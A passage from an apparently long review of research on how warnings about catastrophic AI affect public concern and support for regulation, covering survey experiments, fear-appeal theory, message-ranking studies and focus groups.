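| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance if no effect were real. The adjusted values correct for this.

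The headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one, as both their critics and defenders would expect, but the effect was modest, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People who read them also tended to rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Six of the seven differences in those ratings were positive, including the only significant one, which was in February. Distraction should have lowered the ratings.

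The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the threshold. Reading about the end of humanity might well make a biased hiring program seem less significant. The larger June experiment found no such fall, which suggests the May result was a fluke. But the June participants were all American, so Hoes and Gilardi never repeated the British half of the May experiment.

A result that isn't significant can still hide a real effect, so it helps to work out how large a fall the June data allow. The difference in impact was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. Together these imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly

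0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.2 to +0.4

The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings of present harms gives lower limits of about −0.2 and −0.1, so any distraction among these Americans was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

Participants also worried more about present harms. In every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they gave high scores to anything that sounded serious, or did not picture extinction vividly.

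### Limits of the experiments

Five headlines give people only limited exposure to the story. A two-hour film, or a month of coverage like that of September 2026, could affect them differently. Hoes and Gilardi also measured responses immediately after participants read the headlines. Distraction may take longer to appear, since it partly concerns what people choose to read, discuss and campaign about in the following weeks.

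Concern about present harms was already high and had little room to rise, so the experiments may underestimate how far fear of catastrophe spreads to other AI risks. This doesn't weaken the test for distraction, because high ratings have plenty of room to fall. A more serious problem is that by 2024 everyone, including the control group, had already lived through the pause letter and the extinction statement. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a few more headlines rather than the first ones.

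Separate ratings also let people score every risk highly, whereas in practice they have to choose which risks to pay attention to. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the article's main text covers only the three ratings. Its title says flatly that stories of existential risk "do not distract". Hoes put it more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

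### Other studies of exposure

None of the other exposure studies tests for distraction, but they help show how much a warning can change opinion. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used an even weaker exposure than the Zurich headlines. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, followed by one sentence, two sentences or nothing more. The "social progress" sentence mentioned solving many of the world's problems, while the "Pandora's box" sentence ended with the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants also saw pictures, including Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the Terminator.

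Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was small (0.17 standard deviations) but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show that the warning alone reduced support for AI.

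Pictures alone had no clear effect, but they had an effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read about the end of humanity next to images of film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about progress next to images of Siri and the Echo Dot. This is some evidence for the worry about *Terminator* pictures in news reports, although the pictures strengthened the warning rather than making it sound silly.

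In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. The control group read only a definition of AI. Two other groups also read a mock news article of just over 400 words, one about AI's benefits and the other about its risks. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 but did not reduce support for regulation.

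These effects are much larger than those of a single sentence, so the length and detail of a message probably matter a good deal. But the frightening article dealt mainly with jobs, health care, public safety and schools. The result therefore shows that a story about everyday harms can increase support for regulation, and provides little evidence about stories of an intelligence explosion. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so no one in it was removed for this reason, and the remaining article readers may have been slightly more patient than the control group.

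A book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026 came much closer to the popular story. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

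The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so it could only jump from one range to the next. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% to 96%.

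The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, but afterwards people less familiar with the subject tended to give higher ones. Newcomers also became more confident. If the aim is accurate beliefs, this is a mixed result at best, because the newcomers' estimates moved furthest from those of the self-described experts.

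Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event. An audience that has just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. People who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are also unusual. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard question, however, told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

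Noah Wilson's pilot study tested the story of superintelligence itself. Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and the rest paid participants, to read one of four short texts, which took about three minutes on average. Of those who read the text explaining superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Each text had only about 25 readers, so these figures represent 13 and 14 people.

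Wilson did not measure participants' views beforehand. Participants instead reported how much the text had changed their views, which people judge poorly. Some will also say that a text affected them because they can tell that this is the answer the researcher wants. Every participant read a warning, so the pilot can't show what people would have said after reading an unrelated text. It could have shown whether one warning works better than another, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concluded that the study confirmed that public views are easy to influence. The results are better evidence that a larger experiment would be worth running than they are for that conclusion.

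The randomised experiments thus support a smaller effect than the two studies without control groups might suggest. None of the four studies tested whether reading about extinction made people less concerned about a present harm, so the evidence against such a distraction still comes almost entirely from Hoes and Gilardi.

### Distraction in institutions

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the Zurich survey experiments are evidence against the idea that these stories distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how the stories affect political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a minister could be as worried about bias as before and still assign the department's only AI specialists to other work.

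Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that this kind of distraction did happen. They describe a "visibility gap" between well-documented harms and the agendas of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, which in their view concentrated on speculative catastrophes. Their review of 167 papers sorts the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage, and shows that researchers had plenty of present harms to report to governments. But it doesn't measure how much time or money governments spent on these harms before the warnings of 2023, so it can't show that the warnings reduced either.

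Three of the four roundtables on risks at Bletchley covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other international processes and national governments were already handling problems such as bias and misinformation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find this reasonable, since a climate summit also focuses on global warming rather than local air pollution.

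Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, analyzed the distraction argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

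They found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction. Executives dominate policy in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies gained their influence by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

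The California case is some evidence against the distraction argument, because the bill about catastrophe was the one that failed. But legislators, lobbyists and campaigners spent time on the vetoed bill, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time. Most of the examples have the same problem. They show that work on present harms continued, but not whether there would have been more of it without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which someone worried about runaway AI might consider useless.

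Part of their case comes from an earlier analysis of search data and funding, which found that searches for campaigners against present harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. Copyright was a possible exception, because interest in it tended to be slightly lower when interest in existential risk was higher. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. This suggests that support did not suddenly fall, but it is weak evidence because it is only one grant and foundations can take many months to change their priorities.

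Both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and researchers who study present harms have an interest in where the funding goes.

Records of what officials discussed give slightly more direct evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which fits *Nature*'s complaint about who gets to speak. The hearings' subjects fit that complaint less well, since one hearing was about the future of journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Industry witnesses may also have dominated because large companies already had the access and resources, the reason Swoboda and colleagues give.

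News coverage does not seem to have abandoned present harms either. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), tangible problems such as misinformation and the misuse of AI were more prominent in journalism than in academic papers. Parliaments still discuss present harms too. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats. Because the study selected debates about work, this figure doesn't show whether other AI debates were taking up time once spent on workers.

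Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence lead to poor analysis and so to poor governance. This complaint differs from the one about distraction, because a parliament could divide its time fairly between present and future risks and still analyse them poorly. Distraction is easier to test for in principle. A test would require records of staff time, spending and hearings from before and after a surge in warnings, ideally from some governments that took up the story and some that ignored it.

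## How fear and hope affect support for regulation

The frightening headlines in the University of Zurich experiments made AI seem somewhat more dangerous, but people who see more danger don't always want more rules. Some decide that nobody can prevent it and stop thinking about it. Psychologists have studied these different reactions since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, driving and disease.

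### From fear to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a serious and likely danger to get people to follow a recommendation. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages persuade people in some studies and backfire in others. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to environmental and technological hazards. It has four steps:

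1. **People judge the threat.** They consider how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. **If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy.** They ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on what they already believe.
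3. **If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, they deal with the danger.** They change their attitudes, plans or behaviour. Witte calls this danger control.
4. **If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they deal with their fear instead.** They avoid the subject, deny the danger or feel that someone is manipulating them. Witte calls this fear control.

People who fear skin cancer will buy sunscreen if they trust it to work, but will try not to think about the disease if they believe it is already too late.

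Suppose a person rates threat and efficacy from 0 to 10, and rates efficacy at 6. A message that raises their perceived threat from 2 to 5 makes them more willing to act, but one that raises it to 7 makes them give up. Witte calls the point where perceived threat starts to exceed perceived efficacy the critical point. A person who rates efficacy at 1 reaches it at a much lower level of threat, so the same alarming message can motivate one reader and discourage another.

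The numbers are only illustrative, because threat and efficacy have no common unit and nobody can calculate the critical point in advance. If a warning fails, supporters of the model can therefore defend it by saying that efficacy was too low, unless the researchers measured efficacy separately.

Witte uses radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer, to show why a warning must make people feel threatened. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public response was minimal because people did not think radon threatened them. A story that makes AI seem dangerous could therefore help, even if it is not enough on its own.

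People find some hazards both dreaded and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents and runaway AI. Witte suggested that people see such hazards as a serious threat but have little confidence that anything they can do will protect them. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear plants, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

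### Two sample messages

Two invented messages about an intelligence explosion show how the model works. The doom message reads:

> AI will soon build better AI without us. Within a few years it will be far smarter than any human, and it will almost certainly kill everyone.

The testing message describes the same danger but adds a rule:

> AI will soon build better AI without us. Within a few years it will be far smarter than any human, and without outside checks it will almost certainly kill everyone. Congress can require independent inspectors to test the most powerful models and halt any project that fails. Ask your representative to vote for this.

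| What the reader judges | Doom message | Testing message |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| How likely is it? | Almost certain | Almost certain without outside checks |
| Would the response work? | No response offered | Inspectors could halt a dangerous project |
| Can I help bring it about? | Nothing to do | Contact a representative |
| Predicted reaction | Avoidance, denial or anger | Support for the rule |

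The words "almost certainly" make the threat seem larger, but in the doom message they also imply that nothing will help. The testing message describes an equally severe danger, but the condition "without outside checks" implies that action could help.

The predictions depend on the reader. Someone who already believes in an international treaty can think of a response to the doom message without prompting. Someone who considers superintelligence science fiction will ignore both messages at the first step.

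Readers may also doubt that inspections would work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the messaging firm held in July and August. Some liberals feared that companies would flout regulations or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would stop China if America restrained itself. A more frightening description of AI would not answer these doubts about efficacy.

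Participants in the first round of focus groups also supported six specific policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how common this is, but the result suggests that people can support a specific policy for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

Both sample messages would leave people with inaccurate beliefs because they present an intelligence explosion as certain, and extinction as almost certain without intervention. The testing message also implies that inspections would prevent the disaster, which nobody has shown. A more accurate version would say that AI *could* escape control and that inspections would improve the chance of noticing in time. The model does not predict how much less persuasive this version would be.

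### What experiments on fear appeals show

Fear appeals work on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none.

The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

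| Type of message or audience | Samples | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| University students | 145 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| General population | 45 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
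| Environmental or social issues | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, as Witte's model would suggest. But messages without one still worked, which counts against the stronger claim that fear backfires unless the message offers a solution. They may have worked because people already know what to do about many familiar dangers. Smokers, for example, know they can quit. Far fewer people know what to do about superintelligence, so the effect of the doom message may be smaller than 0.21.

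The studies with and without efficacy statements may also have differed in other ways, so an experiment that varies efficacy directly is more informative. One by Wong and Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, found a large difference. The frightening message changed intentions by −0.01 in the low-efficacy sample and 0.81 in the high-efficacy one, with nearly 280 people in each.

Highly frightening messages were not clearly more persuasive than moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, they did 0.05 standard deviations worse, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss. Still, writers have no good reason to expect that exaggerating "a serious risk" into "almost certain death" will make a message more persuasive.

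### The dispute over backfiring

The belief that fear backfires goes back at least to a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the three reactions they identified: inattention, aggression towards whoever gives the warning, and defensive avoidance. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* shows that experts still disagree. Kok and colleagues think fear appeals work only in very rare cases, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them.

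Some messages have clearly backfired. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to encourage vaccination strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, but these are average effects, and individual messages may still have backfired. About 85% of the variation between their results was beyond what chance would explain. Mentioning death did not make messages significantly less effective, although Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to avoid reminders of it.

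Part of the dispute is over whether a message has worked if it changes people's minds but not what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw a flipchart without one.

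Critics also point to evidence that positive messages work better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of following advice on infectious disease were more persuasive than messages about the downsides of ignoring it. This comparison differs slightly from one between hope and fear, because a message about downsides need not be frightening. Still, it suggests that researchers should compare frightening messages with hopeful ones as well as with no message.

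### Climate change as a comparison

Most of this research concerns individual choices. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, 202 involved health messages, and the participants were on average about 23 years old. Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, but no one can protect themselves from runaway AI in the same way. A reader who contacts a representative has to believe that the representative will listen, that the law will pass, that companies will obey it and that it will reduce the danger. If the reader gives each of these four steps an even chance, the chance that all four succeed is

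0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

Even then, the law might have passed without that reader's help. A message about AI policy therefore has to overcome more doubt than one about sunscreen.

Climate change is a closer comparison because reducing it also depends on laws and international cooperation. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release about research led by Sarah Gradidge at Anglia Ruskin University, reports a survey of 418 people in Britain that measured ten emotions and support for policies such as higher taxes on airlines and fossil fuels. People who felt fearful supported the policies more, while people who felt dread supported them less. The researchers define dread as overwhelming fear combined with a sense that the outcome is inevitable, which closely resembles Witte's combination of high threat and low efficacy.

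Gradidge concluded that campaigners should aim for a manageable level of fear, but the survey only weakly supports this advice. It measured how people felt at the time, whether or not they were thinking about the climate, and it did not test any campaign message. A gloomy person may have less faith in any policy. Fear and dread are also hard to separate statistically because people often feel both.

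The comparison between climate change and AI has other weaknesses. People can see floods and heatwaves, and they have argued about fuel taxes for decades. An intelligence explosion has not happened, and few voters know what an AI audit involves. Climate campaigns can also recommend personal actions, such as flying less, but there are hardly any in stories about superintelligence.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on other distant policy problems, one about satellites and one about science funding. Participants worked with an AI system to imagine living through the consequences. This made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's description did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but the effect on policy attitudes was less dependable. A vivid film about AI could similarly make the danger feel real without producing much support for regulation.

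Witte's model also treats some political action as avoidance. It classifies angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as fear control, because the protesters are rejecting the official message. This classification makes sense if the authorities want residents to learn an evacuation plan. But protest can also force a government to inspect the reactor, and angry letters about AI could help pass a safety law. A study that counted all anger as rejection would miss these effects.

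### Roniger's experiment

The most direct test of fear and hope in messages about catastrophic AI is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they escaped control. They differed in emphasis:

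- The fear article covered only the risks.
- The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks.
- The mixed article began with fear and moved to hope.

Readers reported the emotions they had felt. Participants then rated the risks of AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely a disaster was within five and ten years. They also said whether they would support a federal agency for AI, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines in the United States. Another question asked about a six-month pause on certain AI development and summarised different opinions about it, which made it a fairer test than simply asking whether people agreed. Finally, participants said whether they planned to read more about AI risks or discuss them in the next six months.

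| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What helped explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling fear, and finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal agency | All three raised it, with hope highest | Feeling fear, believing regulation would work, and finding the article credible |
| Support for a pause | Fear had the strongest effect | Fear increased support, and hope reduced it |
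| Plans to read or talk about AI risks | Fear and hope both raised them slightly | Feeling either emotion |

In the control group, 2% of people gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. With about 300 people per group, that is roughly six people compared with 27, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The fear article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's level. But it was less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the effect of fear.

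The result for regulation is easy to overstate. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. For two groups of 300, a difference has to reach about

1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

to count as significant, so hope may have had a small advantage or none. The firmer finding is that each article raised support for regulation compared with reading nothing.

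Fear and hope also both seem to have contributed to support for regulation. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they read. The hope article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by convincing readers that regulation would work. This fits Witte's account, in which the threat gives people a reason to act and efficacy makes action seem worthwhile.

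Readers of the fear article supported both the agency and the pause more than the control group did, so their answers showed no sign of denial. The article described catastrophe as possible, so it was less extreme than the doom message. The survey questions also named two responses, which may have given readers the sense of efficacy that the article lacked. People who read a book about certain extinction at home don't see those questions.

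It is less clear why fear raised support for a pause more than for an agency. People may be more confident that a pause would work, because they can easily understand how stopping development would stop the danger. An agency requires trust in officials and technical tests. In Roniger's comparison of the political parties, Republicans saw higher risks but were less supportive of regulation, which shows that perceived danger is not enough to make people support it.

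### Limits of the experiment

Roniger wrote the articles to be comparable but used only one for each emotional approach, so any other difference between them could have affected the results. For example, a clearer paragraph about regulators might have made the hope article persuasive without making readers more hopeful.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effects. Roniger randomly assigned the articles but could not randomly assign emotions or beliefs. People who already liked regulation may have been more inclined to say it would work, so the link between the two views does not prove that one caused the other. An experiment could test this better by giving everyone the same warning and varying only a paragraph about whether a rule had worked elsewhere.

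Roniger completed the project over one summer and acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Participants read one article and answered questions immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the effects lasted a week or would have persisted after participants read a counterargument. It also does not show whether those who planned to discuss AI went on to do so.

The policy questions were also fairly simple. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers a better way to measure views on AI policy. It uses three statements about slowing AI development and three about banning advanced AI, then averages the responses to each set. One of the statements opposes regulation, which helps offset people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

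### Newer evidence

No direct replication of Roniger's experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but several studies relate to parts of it. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026). In their main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' views. They also gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and analysed 97 people's answers from before and after reading.

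These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. The data on testing were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. Some loss of confidence may be reasonable, since safety tests are imperfect. But it is a problem for a campaign that uses frightening stories to win support for mandatory testing, because the stories may make people doubt that testing works.

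However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of what people read. The other groups answered the same questions, but the researchers did not use them as a check when analyzing the frightening articles. That analysis also included no hopeful version.

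Less dramatic dangers can also increase support for a halt. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about the deceptive use of AI in elections became more supportive of stopping AI development and use altogether, and wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections. Even in the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban, so fear of superintelligence is not the only reason people support one.

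Hope about AI itself, rather than about the rules for it, can reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. The *Science Communication* experiment found no such loss of support after an article about AI's benefits, so the effect may depend on the message's topic. Roniger's hope article differed because it described the danger and offered hope about reducing it.

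Even hope about safety could weaken support for regulation if it is too strong. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, found that people's views on whether existing EU regulation was adequate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. An article that leaves readers thinking regulators already have AI under control may therefore reduce demand for new rules. Roniger's readers learned about promising efforts and still wanted a new agency, perhaps because the article did not suggest that those efforts were enough.

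## Which messages and messengers persuade people

All three of Roniger's articles warned of catastrophe. Advocates of AI rules could talk about jobs or children instead. They also have to decide who should speak, because people may believe a warning from one person and dismiss the same warning from another.

### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise. They argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor feel for exponential growth and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover. The first reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people protect their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch someone's attention and then put them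 off the argument. As for growth, something that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, and most people would guess far less.

Each problem would need a different remedy. If talk of death puts people off, campaigners should stop mentioning extinction. If exponential growth is the obstacle, a clearer explanation of doubling might be enough. If the danger is too unfamiliar, a real case or an everyday comparison could help. In the pilot study, Wilson used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company, but the study's design could not show whether it helped.

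Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The point about death looks weakest, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals mentioning death were not significantly less effective than other fear appeals. Early warnings of mortal danger also moved the people who now work on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues include themselves in that group and suggest its members are unusual.

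### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages dealt with each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

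This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage over ordinary ratings is that people can't give every message top marks.

Of the six message themes, jobs and children did best, and existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality.

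A small invented example shows how such scores work. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows:

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as "least" from the number of times they chose it as "most", then divide by how often it appeared. People make one choice of each kind in every question, so the four scores add up to zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all four are good.

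Suppose the jobs message, read on its own, would lead 12 people in 100 to contact their representative, and the extinction message would lead 10. The ten people could easily produce this table in that case, but they could also produce it if neither message would persuade anybody. Only a randomised experiment that counted who contacted a representative could distinguish the two cases.

The ranking rests on a lot of data. Each person saw 60 messages (15 × 4), counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A campaign with room for only one message could reasonably use the results to choose it, since messages also compete for attention outside surveys. But the results show which messages people find compelling when they compare them, and people are not always good at predicting what will move them to act.

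Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average, while the other two averaged about zero. A poorly written sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely thought of doing anything political about their jobs, even though they cared a great deal about them. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about children may be more useful to a campaign, because all three scored consistently and people without children liked them too.

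### From everyday harms to safety rules

Even a successful campaign about children might not produce the rules that an intelligence explosion would require. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting policy agenda on "the environment".

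They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Such limits could protect teenagers but would not slow or supervise AI that automates AI research. Campaigners would have to keep pressing for wider rules after the first law passed, when much of the public might think the problem was solved.

A later essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, makes the same case, though it accepts that warnings of extinction have worked with British parliamentarians. It cites a survey by Seismic and says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while such warnings became more common. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, also cited Seismic's research but wrote that concern had held steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, and even a real fall in concern would not show that the warnings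 caused it.

### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July and August 2026, Engagious used a dial test to measure how groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded to a longer argument. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The script began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposed rules.

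In the July round, the case for taking catastrophe seriously relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

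The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make serious warnings seem silly. The films don't seem to have had that effect here, perhaps because participants heard about a real event at the same time.

The focus groups don't show that the incident caused the whole change, because Engagious also altered several other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The groups were small and not a random sample of voters, and people in a focus group influence one another. A proper test would randomly assign people in a large sample to hear either the executives' warnings or the account of the incident, with everything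 else the same.

The six measures that first-round participants supported, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, were:

- government testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
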